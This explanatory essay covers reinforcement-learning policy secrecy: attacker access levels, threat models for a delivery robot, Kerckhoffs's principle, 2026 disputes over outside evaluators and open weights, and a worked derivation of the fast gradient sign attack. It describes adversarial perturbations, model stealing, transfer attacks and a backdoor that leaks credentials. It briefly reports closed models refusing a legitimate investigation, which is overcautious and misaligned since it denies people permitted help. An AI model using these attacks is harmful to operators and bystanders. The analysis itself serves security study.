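# Why trained reinforcement-learning policies are kept private, and what an attacker can do at each level of access

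## What a trained policy is and what can be hidden about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well the step served the task. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Engineers have used the method for games, robots, driving and energy management. Developers of language models use it after the initial training on text to bring a model's answers closer to what people want. Training produces a policy, which is the function that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions.

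Companies that deploy such policies usually let outsiders see what the agent does but very little of how it works. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual reason in passing, which is that owners keep trained models private "to avoid easy attacks". What owners keep private, and from whom, varies a good deal between products, and researchers have used the term "black-box" for attackers who have quite different amounts of information.

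### A delivery robot

The state, *s*, of a robot that carries parcels along pavements is its whole situation, including its position and speed, where the pedestrians are, and the ice around the next corner. The robot has only camera images and wheel readings, which make up its observation, *x*. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks and defences, therefore treats the policy as a function of observations. Many papers ignore the difference and write *s* for both.

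At each step the robot picks an action *a*, such as forward, left, right or stop. The transition dynamics, *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), give the probability of each next state *s′*. For example, "forward" moves the robot a metre on dry paving, but on ice the robot may move half that distance and turn sideways. A reward function assigns a number *r* to the step.

Suppose the engineers set a reward of −1 for each step on the road and +10 for the step that completes a delivery. Training maximises the discounted return,

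*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a delivery on the third step earns −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, and a delivery on the fifth earns about 3.1, so training favours the short route. If the short route crosses a busy cycle lane, the engineers had better add a penalty for collisions. An outsider who reads the reward function learns which mistakes they thought of and which they forgot.

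The policy is written π(*a* | *x*), the probability of action *a* given observation *x*. At a crossing, it might assign a probability of 0.70 to stopping, 0.25 to going forward and 0.05 to turning left. The value *V*(*s*) is the agent's expected return from state *s* if it follows its policy, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is its expected return if it first takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy.

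For a small enough problem a table can hold all of this. Lei, Ye and colleagues, in *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a robot looking for an object on a grid of squares with four possible moves, where one number for each square and move is enough. Camera images come in far too many varieties for a table, so a neural network takes its place: layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number. These numbers are the weights, θ. A training algorithm works out how an error measure, the loss *L*, would respond to a tiny change in each weight, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

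θ ← θ − α∇_θ*L*,

where α is the learning rate and ∇_θ*L*, the gradient, collects all those responses.

The same calculation works on the input. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* measures how the loss would change if one pixel of the camera image became slightly brighter. Engineers have little use for this gradient after training, but an attacker can use it to find the small changes to the image that most disturb the robot's choice. Calculating it exactly requires the weights.

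Whether the policy contains the value estimates depends on the algorithm. A deep Q-network (DQN) computes *Q* for every available action and the agent takes the action with the highest value, so the same network is both the value function and the policy. DDPG, an algorithm for continuous controls such as steering angles, trains an "actor" network that chooses the action and a separate value network that scores the choice, and only the actor has to be installed on the robot.

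Robot makers can also keep the training setup private. They typically train in a simulator, because training on real streets is expensive and dangerous. The simulator's dynamics and the reward function together form the training environment. Schott and colleagues point out that the reward function is used only during training. A finished robot needs its weights and its architecture (the layout of the network) to run, but not the reward function, the simulator or the training logs.

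The same terms apply to language models, where the observation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text or a call to an outside tool. The reward often comes from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a diagram of the training pipeline for OpenAI's InstructGPT that marks this reward network "not released".

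### What the owner can hide

A policy reaches its users in three main ways. The company can run it on its own servers and send back only actions, so a robot would send camera images to the server and receive motor commands. It can put the policy inside a product that the customer takes home. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Vassilev and colleagues describe hosting and open release as decisions that shape which attacks are possible. A physical product falls between the two, because the customer has the policy but it is protected by whatever safeguards the maker built in.

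| What the owner may hide | Policy on the company's server | Product the customer owns | Public download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Staff with access, and possibly the cloud host | Inside the device; a customer must defeat its protection to read them | Everyone |
| Architecture | Staff | Inside the device, as code or a compiled model | Everyone |
| Training algorithm and hyperparameters | Staff, and readers of any paper the company published | The same people; the device does not need them | Everyone, if the publisher describes them |
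| Reward function | Staff | Staff | Everyone, if the publisher releases the training code |
| Simulator | Staff and its vendor; everyone, if it is a public one | The same people | The same people, unless the publisher adds it |
| Training data | Staff and the data's suppliers | Staff and suppliers | Everyone, if the publisher releases it |
| Action probabilities and value estimates | Staff; customers, if the interface returns them | In the device's memory as it runs; invisible in its behaviour | Anyone can compute whatever the released networks output |

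Hyperparameters, in the third row, are the settings engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate α, the discount factor γ and the number of layers. The policy's design consists of these settings, the architecture, the algorithm and any public model used as a starting point. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers of generative models commonly build on large pre-trained models from other organisations. Makers of vision-language-action models (networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements) can do the same. If the delivery company started with a public model and trained it further, an outsider can download a model closely related to the robot's policy without stealing anything.

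The simulators in the simulator row also vary widely in how private they are. For an agent that plays a commercial video game, the training environment is more or less the game itself, which anyone can buy. A delivery company may have spent years building a simulated city with its own pedestrians and friction tables, and may guard it about as closely as the weights.

The last row depends partly on the interface the company chooses. Customers may get the bare action, "stop", or the action together with its probability of 0.70. Vassilev and colleagues treat this as a difference in the richness of query access (the ability to submit inputs and read the replies). Schott and colleagues classify black-box attack methods by whether they need scores or probabilities, or only the chosen action. Withholding the probabilities does not always keep them secret. If the server picks its action at random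 according to the policy's probabilities, a customer can submit one image a hundred times, count about seventy stops, and get a fair estimate. If the server always returns the most probable action, the customer learns only which action that is. Repeating an input hardly works on a street, because the exact same scene never recurs.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

Security researchers classify attackers by how much access they have to the victim, the deployed policy under attack. A white-box attacker has the victim's architecture and weights, so it can compute gradients and run the policy privately as often as it likes. A grey-box attacker lacks the weights but knows some or all of the design, or sees some internal outputs such as action probabilities. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs.

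These definitions classify attackers mainly by whether they have the weights. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and count an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data as "grey-box". That distinction is sensible for attacks that try to reconstruct private training records, but it fits a stolen robot policy badly. The thief can compute every gradient of the network without ever seeing a training log, yet is put in the same class as someone who has only read the company's paper on its architecture. The NIST definition's treatment of adaptive attacks is worth keeping. An attacker designs these with full knowledge of the defences in place, and the definition calls for researchers to track that knowledge explicitly.

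Specialists in reinforcement learning often skip the grey-box category and use only white-box and black-box. Schott and colleagues do this, and their black-box attacker has "limited or no knowledge" of the agent's workings. Xiao and colleagues use the same two classes, and their black-box attacker may or may not know the architecture and may or may not be able to query the policy. An attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights is therefore black-box in their scheme and grey-box in NIST's.

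The training environment is a harder case than any of these, because an attacker can have access to it while knowing nothing about the policy. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a black-box attacker as one who has no information about the target policy but can still interact with the unattacked environment, and describes this assumption as widely used in earlier work. In the paper's example, the task is CartPole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, and the victim is an unknown model trained with PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm. The attacker trains its own agent on the same task with DQN, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, and prepares the attack on that agent as a surrogate for the victim.

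In CartPole this assumption costs nothing, since everybody has CartPole. For the delivery robot it would mean that the attacker has the simulated city.

Xiao and colleagues classify twelve attacks in a table with columns for whether each needs the victim's architecture, its parameters or queries to it. The table has no column for access to the training environment, so that assumption is easy to miss. One black-box attack, which they take from earlier work, prepares a perturbation on a surrogate and transfers it to the victim. It has "No" in all three columns, although they state in the text that it requires access to the original training environment. Another of their black-box attacks trains a surrogate to imitate the victim using the victim's raw *Q*-values, one number per action. Somebody watching a robot on a pavement would see only the action it takes at each moment, so an attacker who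 has the *Q*-values is grey-box by the definitions above.

The word "black-box" in a paper's title reveals little about how exposed a given product is. A reader also has to find out whether the attacker had access to the environment and what each query returned.

He and colleagues also consider it easy in practice for an attacker to see the victim's states, actions and rewards during an attack. This is true in a benchmark, but a bystander watching the robot on the street can see where it goes and guess what its cameras pick up, but can't see a reward, because the reward function stayed with the training code. An attacker who wants a score to optimise must invent one, such as how many minutes late the parcel arrives.

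### What an attacker can do

Knowing how a policy works is one matter and being able to interfere with it is another. Vassilev and colleagues keep the two apart, and for predictive systems such as classifiers they list six capabilities:

- control of training data;
- control of the model's parameters;
- control of the data that the deployed model receives;
- control of source code;
- query access;
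- "label limit", really a restriction, under which the attacker cannot choose the labels on the training examples it corrupts.

Their list for generative models is shorter, but it adds control of resources that the model will read while it works, such as web pages and documents.

An attacker of a reinforcement-learning agent may be able to alter its observations. The standard method is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the observation that is chosen to make the agent act badly and whose size, by some agreed measure, is at most ε. Xiao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make such changes through malicious software in the program that processes camera images, or by interfering with the wireless link between a robot and the computer that steers it. Finding a perturbation takes less work if the attacker knows the policy's network. Schott and colleagues estimate that the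 simplest gradient attacks need one forward and one backward pass through the network for each observation, while attackers who can only query the policy typically need hundreds or thousands of queries.

An attacker can also interfere with the robot's actions and physics. They might corrupt the signal between its controller and its motors, so that a command to turn ten degrees turns it fifteen. Or they might change the transition dynamics. Xiao and colleagues mention altering a road surface or the way a robot's mass is distributed. Any customer could change the delivery robot's mass distribution by handing it a parcel with a loose iron weight inside. The customer needs no access to software and no knowledge of the policy beyond a suspicion that it was never trained with such a load.

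Other attackers act in the same world as the victim. A pedestrian steps into the robot's path, or a rival company's robot takes the same pavement. An agent trained to make a particular victim fail through ordinary moves like these is an adversarial policy. (Schott and colleagues use the term more broadly, including for networks that learn to produce perturbations.) Neither of NIST's two lists includes this capability. The closest entry is control of the data the deployed model receives, but a pedestrian changes what the robot's camera records without editing the image. The omission is understandable in a taxonomy of classifiers and generative models, but it is a serious gap for agents that share a street or a game with strangers, because strangers need no privileges to act this way.

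Altering training differs from the other capabilities because it happens before the policy exists. The best-known result is a backdoor, behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular sticker on a lamp post. Vassilev and colleagues observe that a backdoor attack through data requires control over some of the training examples and over what the finished system later encounters, so that the trigger appears. A contractor who runs the training for a company could also plant a backdoor through the source code.

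Being able to read a policy's weights does not let an attacker change the deployed policy. Anyone who downloads a public policy can modify that copy, but the company's robots keep running the original. To change what the robots run, an attacker must get the modified file onto the company's server or into its update channel.

### Six attackers

The table shows who might have each level of access. The victim is the delivery robot, except in the rival player's case, where it is an agent in a commercial game.

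| Attacker | Knows about the policy | Has the training environment? | Can do | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief of the weight file | Weights and architecture | Not from the file alone | Run the policy in private and compute gradients; needs another route to touch a real robot | White-box |
| Former engineer | Architecture, algorithm, hyperparameters, base model | Knows how it works; may be able to rebuild it | Train a surrogate to the same design | Grey-box |
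| Customer | Inputs it supplies and actions that come back | Usually not | Send queries, load odd parcels, take the device apart | Black-box; grey-box if the interface returns probabilities |
| Rival player | The agent's moves | Usually yes: the game is on sale | Play match after match against the agent and train an opponent | Black-box |
| Bystander | What the robot does in view | No | Stand in the way, put objects or stickers in the street | Black-box, without queries at will |
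| Supplier of training data | Its own share of the data, perhaps some of the design | Rarely | Alter examples before training | Black-box or grey-box, depending on what the contract discloses |

A file of weights is a long list of numbers. Some formats store the architecture in the same file, while others leave it in separate code. A thief who gets only the numbers has to reconstruct the architecture, but can infer much of the layout from the sizes of the number blocks. Under NIST's definitions, this attacker would be grey-box unless they also took the training data.

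A stolen weights file goes out of date faster than a former engineer's knowledge. Each retraining gives the robot new weights, so the stolen file gradually becomes less like the deployed policy, but companies replace an architecture or a simulator less often than they retrain. One person can also fit more than one row. A former engineer who buys a robot can query it like any customer and also knows how it was designed, and a customer who defeats the device's protection has the weights.

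## The argument for secrecy and the objections to it

### Four reasons for keeping a policy private

The company that runs the delivery robots may keep its policy private to protect its investment. It has paid for engineers, computing time and a simulated city, and a rival who obtained the weights would get the result for almost nothing. The company may also want to make the robots harder to attack, since an attacker trying to send them into a canal has less information to use if the policy is secret.

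Another reason for secrecy is that other people might misuse a copy of the policy. This risk is small for a parcel robot, whose policy is good for little besides delivering parcels, but large for a language model that can help someone write malicious software. Such misuse harms third parties even if the company's own service runs perfectly. The company may also want to protect its training data, since the robots' cameras have filmed pedestrians and front doors, and a network's weights can retain traces of its training examples.

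Researchers usually give the commercial and security reasons together. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, observe that vendors generally deploy these policies as black boxes, which prevents "direct plagiarization or modification by malicious users". *Revealing the Risk of Hyper-parameter Leakage in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025), which introduces the HyperInfer attack, gives both reasons in one phrase: "To safeguard intellectual property and mitigate security vulnerabilities". According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, likewise withholds some safety information from the public because malicious actors could use it and some because it is commercially sensitive.

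The commercial and security reasons for secrecy call for different protection. A patent or a licence can protect an investment even when the weights are public, but neither will stop a vandal from using a sticker to fool the agent. The commercial reason alone is enough to explain why companies hide their policies, so their secrecy is weak evidence that hiding policies makes the agents safer.

### The robustness argument

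The claim that secrecy makes an agent harder to attack depends on four premises:

1. The policy has weaknesses that its owner cannot remove.
2. Attackers can find those weaknesses much more cheaply with the weights than without them.
3. The owner can keep the weights from attackers for as long as the agent is in use.
4. Secrecy hinders attackers more than it hinders the people who would find and repair faults.

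An owner who has left a fault in place may simply not have looked for it, rather than being unable to remove it. Secrecy reduces the pressure to look, because outsiders are unlikely to find the fault and embarrass the company. The best reply is that no amount of looking would be enough, because there are too many possible inputs to test. An image of 64 by 64 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ forms, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. They add that retraining on the examples that failed, the main repair available after black-box tests, may leave the underlying problem in place.

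This reply supports a weaker premise than the one in the list. Much like the makers of ordinary software, an owner can probably repair many faults one at a time but should expect others to remain. If individual faults are repairable, having more people look for them has some value, which counts against secrecy.

The premise about cost has a different problem, because the cheapest attack, such as the loose iron weight in a parcel, may not need the policy's parameters. A defender of secrecy can answer that access to the parameters exposes other kinds of faults. Casper and colleagues give the example of text that looks like gibberish to a person but makes a language model misbehave. Gradient-guided methods produce such text, and people would almost never find it by guessing.

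Having the weights also saves an attacker time and lets them search at home without being seen. Suppose an attacker without the weights needs a thousand queries, which is within Schott and colleagues' estimate, and each query means watching a real robot at a crossing. If the robot makes 40 crossings a day, the search takes 25 days, all of them in front of the robot's cameras.

But an attacker can use another model's weights to prepare an attack. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two language models with private weights, were prepared on openly released models and then transferred. If that works for robots, keeping the weights secret protects the owner less than the premise suggests.

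The obvious objection to relying on secrecy to keep the weights from attackers is that they can be stolen. A less obvious one is that an attacker can imitate the policy without them. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can put the agent in its normal environment, observe the states it meets and the actions it takes, and train a copy from those observations without accessing the company's server. They do not claim to recover the weights, because different weights can produce the same outputs and an outsider cannot tell which ones the victim has. The weights may therefore still be secret, but that gives the owner little protection if an attack prepared on the copy works on the original.

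A policy is harder to protect from theft when it runs on robots in the street than when it stays on a guarded server, and no owner can promise to protect it forever. A defender of secrecy can reply that even temporary secrecy gives the owner time. French officers made nearly the same argument about military ciphers in the nineteenth century, and it met a well-known objection.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

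In January 1883 a French military journal printed the first part of *La cryptographie militaire*, an article by the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. The article sets six requirements for a cipher that many commanders could share for an unlimited time. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

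Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of the system's physical parts, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines. The key was still supposed to stay secret. He objected to relying on secret parts because, even if every clerk is honest, a secret that many people carry is at risk in every engagement that any of them takes part in. For this reason alone, he condemned the code dictionary that the French army was then using. He wrote that the ministry should accept only a method that it could teach openly in its military schools and that neighbouring countries could copy if they wished.

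Most security engineers know the principle by the short form that Gantmann and Akhawe give in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, "no security through obscurity". They also remark that people often forget the clause about replacing the key. A designer who follows the principle plans as if the enemy already has the design, but does not have to publish it.

How the principle applies to a trained policy depends on whether the weights are more like a key or more like the code dictionary.

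| | Cipher key | Weights of the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A word or a short number | Often millions of numbers |
| Origin | An arbitrary choice, ideally random | Training on a particular task |
| Visible traces | With a good cipher, the messages reveal practically nothing about it | Every action the robot takes depends on them |
| Replacement | The correspondents agree on a new one | The company trains a new policy, tests it and updates every robot |
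| After replacement | The old key does not open new messages | An attack on the old weights may still work |
| Who holds it | The correspondents | Every robot of the same model |

On nearly every row, the weights are closer to the dictionary, which was also bulky, slow to replace and held by every unit that had to use it. They resemble a key in two ways. The company can change them without changing the robot's hardware, and a published architecture is of little use to a rival until someone has trained weights for it.

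Kerckhoffs also rejected the view, held by some officers, that a cipher need only hold for three or four hours because orders in war go out of date so quickly. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every other message in the same key. He thought the ability to change keys was essential, but that it gave false reassurance in the confusion of a long campaign. A company that relies on regular retraining has the same problem. A sticker that causes one robot to make a mistake will probably affect the whole fleet until the next update, and perhaps afterwards if retraining reproduces the fault.

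A good reply to these objections is that a policy has no key. Kerckhoffs could tell the army to give up secret apparatus because a cipher can rely on a secret key instead. Once the weights are public, the delivery company has no comparable secret that would make the robot hard to fool. Kerckhoffs also claimed that a cipher with a public method could be unbreakable in practice, and an owner who cannot remove a policy's weaknesses cannot claim the same for the policy. The principle is therefore a strong argument against building a robot that is safe only while its weights stay secret, but a much weaker argument for giving attackers the weights of a robot already in public use.

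### Two identical fleets

In a hypothetical example, delivery robots in two cities, North and South, have the same hardware and the same weights. North's company publishes the weights, while South's keeps them private, and nobody outside knows that the two policies are identical. Both policies have the same fault: a certain pattern stuck on a kerb makes the robot mistake a cycle lane for pavement.

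Each fleet will be in use for 104 weeks. Suppose attackers find the pattern in week 2 in North, where they can search on their own computers, and in week 50 in South, where they have to try patterns on the street. The table shows how many weeks the robots still have the fault after attackers learn of it. The figures are invented, but they show what the comparison depends on.

| | North, weights published | South, weights private |
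|---|---|---|
| Nobody can repair the fault | 102 | 54 |
| North repairs it in week 6 with outside help; South's own team repairs it in week 80 | 4 | 30 |
| North repairs it in week 6 with outside help; South's own team repairs it in week 40 | 4 | 0 |

If nobody can repair the fault, publication only makes the attacks on North come sooner. If the fault can be repaired, the result depends on how good South's own engineers are, since they are the only people looking for it. The premise that weaknesses are permanent therefore supports the premise that secrecy hurts attackers more than repairers. But a permanent fault also makes secrecy harder to maintain, because the policy's weights have to stay private for as long as the robots are in service.

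Suppose a thief takes South's weights in week 10 and finds the pattern two weeks later. Even if the good team repairs the fault in week 40, South's robots are exposed for 28 weeks, seven times as long as North's. An attacker also doesn't have to steal anything from South. Someone who notices that robots in both cities swerve at the same odd shadow, and guesses that they share a policy, can download it from North. Two companies that start from the same public base model face a milder version of this problem, because the parts they share may include the fault.

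### Who gets to look for faults

One argument for secrecy comes from researchers who build attacks. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained opponents in a simulated football game, and those that could read the victim's internal state did better than those that could not. The researchers argue that better white-box methods should help the people debugging a policy more than the people attacking it, because a policy's creators generally have white-box access and its attackers generally do not.

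The claim is plausible as long as the weights remain private and the company runs the attacks. Neither is guaranteed, and a company with a launch date has some reason not to search thoroughly for faults. The claim also assumes that only the company repairs faults. Customers, university researchers and safety inspectors may want to look for them too, and secrecy shuts them out along with attackers.

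In their paper on audits, Casper and colleagues reported that, as far as was publicly known in January 2024, voluntary outside audits of proprietary systems had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. An auditor who can only submit inputs can prove that a fault exists by finding one, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also adjust the system's outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw. Casper and colleagues argue for white-box access and for what they call outside-the-box access, which covers code, training data, hyperparameters and the results of internal tests.

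*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum, because the auditor examines the system as it will behave in use and stronger forms of access carry more risk. For the delivery robot, both positions are sensible. A black-box test is a good way to learn whether the robot stops for a child in heavy rain, but a poor way to learn whether any sticker would make it drive on.

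The owner can give auditors more access without publishing anything. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor runs arbitrary computations on the developer's servers and gets the results but cannot copy the weights. The developer could also have auditors work in a secure room on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality terms like those for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues judge that such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about that of existing practices, and point out that employees may be the greater risk, since rivals keep trying to hire them. The technical methods still need work, because some results that look harmless, such as the products of weights and the activations feeding into them, may let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

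If arrangements like these work, an owner can keep its policy private and still have outsiders search it for faults. Whether secrecy hinders attackers more than people trying to fix the policy then depends on which outsiders the owner gives access to and on what terms.

Language-model laboratories began to settle those terms in the autumn of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic had promised access comparable to an employee's but had not settled the standards for access, reporting or funding. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, which already had a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators wrote an open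 letter objecting to such commercial ties.

In October Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gave the first detailed terms. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with the lowest of three levels of access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

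This is far more than the audits of 2024 offered, particularly in outside-the-box access. Excluding the architecture still restricts evaluators, because they cannot easily write their own gradient attack on a network without knowing its layout, though they could run one through a tool that Anthropic's staff had prepared. OpenAI had less to report at that point, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quoted the company as still "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors.

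The negotiations also showed how commercial secrecy can interfere with security. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear that findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a laboratory regards as its most valuable intellectual property. Commercial secrecy may therefore keep information from the people best placed to find a model's faults.

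### The open-weight dispute of 2026

A few months earlier, companies had argued in public about whether openness or secrecy makes AI safer. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights that came close to the best American systems. Reports followed that US officials were considering restricting such models. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter defending open weights. It had 77 signatories by 27 July, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026), and more than 270 by 3 August.

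Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) disputes two premises of the robustness argument. Its signatories argue that thieves can breach closed models, and that these models can fail in ways outsiders never see. They expect many independent researchers to find and fix more faults than one company can, and cite open-source software as proof that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. They concede that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

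The comparison with software is weaker than it looks. When a volunteer finds a bug in an open-source program, a maintainer can usually correct the faulty lines and release a new version. Someone who finds an image that fools a robot knows that the network is wrong about that image, but not which of its millions of weights to change. Public scrutiny helps most when flaws are easy to repair, and the two sides of the robustness argument disagree about how easily a network's flaws can be repaired.

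Three days after the letter, Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic. He denied having sought a ban and agreed that open weights help competition and give customers more control. But he thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence takes years. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

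Amodei's example of biological weapons concerns the misuse of a copied model, and it has no counterpart for a robot that carries parcels. The best practical evidence for the other side also concerns what people can do with a model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used open-weight models to help investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Advanced closed models had refused to help because their safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack. This is a good argument for having open models available, but it isn't evidence that a model becomes harder to fool once its weights are public.

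Both camps also had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell the chips, cloud services and software that people use to run open ones. But Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI also signed, although most of their own models are closed.

In October, Microsoft published more practical guidance with the chip maker NVIDIA. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes its central claim: "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". The risk also depends on what the model does and what safeguards surround it. An organisation that runs an open model has to supply the filters and monitoring that a provider would otherwise run. It also has to check where the file came from, because somebody may have altered it on the way. Researchers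 at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to plant a backdoor in a public language model, which made it hand over project credentials when a trigger appeared. The guidance recommends checking a file's cryptographic signature before testing its behaviour, because the tests cannot establish whose file it is.

The two companies also warn that attackers may act on the same published information as defenders, so organisations should respond promptly. A prompt response is harder for a fleet of robots than for a text filter. Once someone publishes a pattern that fools the delivery robot, an attacker only has to print it on a sticker, while the company has to retrain the policy, test it and update every machine.

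## What an attacker can do with the weights

Unlike somebody who watches the delivery robot from the pavement, a thief who copies its weight file can compute exact gradients, rehearse attacks in private, and inspect the network's internal calculations as it chooses an action. The thief still needs a way to affect the robot itself, such as a sticker in front of its camera.

Rehearsing an attack also takes more than the weights. With the weights and a collection of street photographs, the thief can test how the robot would respond to any single image. To learn what happens after a wrong turn, they also need a simulator or some other substitute for the street. Without one, they can find images that produce a wrong action but can't easily check whether that action would send the robot into a canal.

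### The fast gradient sign method

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues were the first to disrupt a trained reinforcement-learning agent in operation by making small changes to its inputs. They borrowed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from research on image classifiers.

An attacker who wants to fool a classifier usually knows the correct label, and pushes the network away from it. A policy's observations come without labels. Huang and colleagues therefore assumed that the policy plays well, and treated its own preferred action, *a*\*, as the correct answer. The loss is then

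*L*(*x*) = −ln π(*a*\* | *x*),

which grows as the policy's confidence in *a*\* falls. At the crossing where the robot gives stopping a probability of 0.70, the loss is 0.36. If that probability fell to 0.30, the loss would be 1.20.

The attacker looks for a change η to the observation that raises *L* as much as possible while moving no pixel by more than ε. For small changes, the loss is roughly linear:

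*L*(*x* + η) ≈ *L*(*x*) + η₁*g*₁ + η₂*g*₂ + … + η_d *g*_d,

where *d* is the number of inputs and *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to input *i*. Each term involves a single input, so the attacker can choose the changes separately. If *g*ᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Together these choices give

η = ε sign(∇ₓ*L*),

with a predicted rise in the loss of ε(|*g*₁| + … + |*g*_d|). The prediction is exact only for a linear function. Huang and colleagues explain that the method still works on deep networks because these often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions.

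Attacking a deep Q-network takes an extra step, because the network always takes the action with the highest *Q*-value. Its policy gives that action a probability of 1, so the loss is −ln 1 = 0. A tiny change to one pixel almost never changes which action has the highest *Q*-value, so the gradient is also zero. A zero gradient doesn't make the network robust, and neither do defences that flatten the gradient on purpose (gradient masking).

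While preparing the attack, Huang and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing choice with a softmax, which turns the *Q*-values into probabilities:

π(*a* | *x*) = exp *Q*(*x*, *a*) / Σ_b exp *Q*(*x*, *b*).

Suppose the robot's *Q*-value is 2.0 for stopping and 1.5 for going forward. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, and a loss of 0.47. Any change to the image that narrows the gap between the two values now raises the loss. With two actions, *a*\* and *b*, the gradient is

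∇ₓ*L* = −(1 − π(*a*\* | *x*)) ∇ₓ[*Q*(*x*, *a*\*) − *Q*(*x*, *b*)],

so the sign method moves every pixel in the direction that shrinks the gap. The softmax exists only in the attacker's calculation. During play the agent still takes the action with the highest value.

### A linear example

For example, a policy might have 100 inputs and two actions, stop and forward. It computes a margin, *m*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀ + *c*, where *c* is a constant, and stops if the margin is positive. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the margin is currently 0.5.

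An attacker who knows the weights lowers each input with a positive weight by ε and raises each input with a negative weight by ε. Each change reduces the margin by 0.1ε, so together they reduce it by 10ε. At ε = 0.05 the margin is zero, and at ε = 0.051 the robot goes forward.

Suppose someone without the weights changes every input by 0.05 in a random direction. Each change moves the margin up or down by 0.005 with equal probability, and most of them cancel out. The total has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.005 = 0.05, a tenth of the change required for the attack. Even at ε = 0.051, random guessing works only if all 100 signs are right, because a single mistake leaves the margin just above zero. The chance of guessing every sign correctly is one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰.

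The difference between aligned and random changes grows with the number of inputs. If all weights have the same magnitude, the effect of aligned changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the typical effect of random changes grows with the square root of that number. The policies that Huang and colleagues attacked take four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs. For a linear policy with that many inputs, aligned changes would have 168 times the typical effect of random ones.

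An attacker without the weights can do better than guess. If the policy returned its margin, an outsider could measure it once, change one input at a time, and know every sign after 101 queries. Having the weights would therefore save an attacker about a hundred queries for this policy. A deep network's gradient changes from one observation to the next, so an attacker without the weights would have to repeat the measurements for every new image.

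### Results on Atari games

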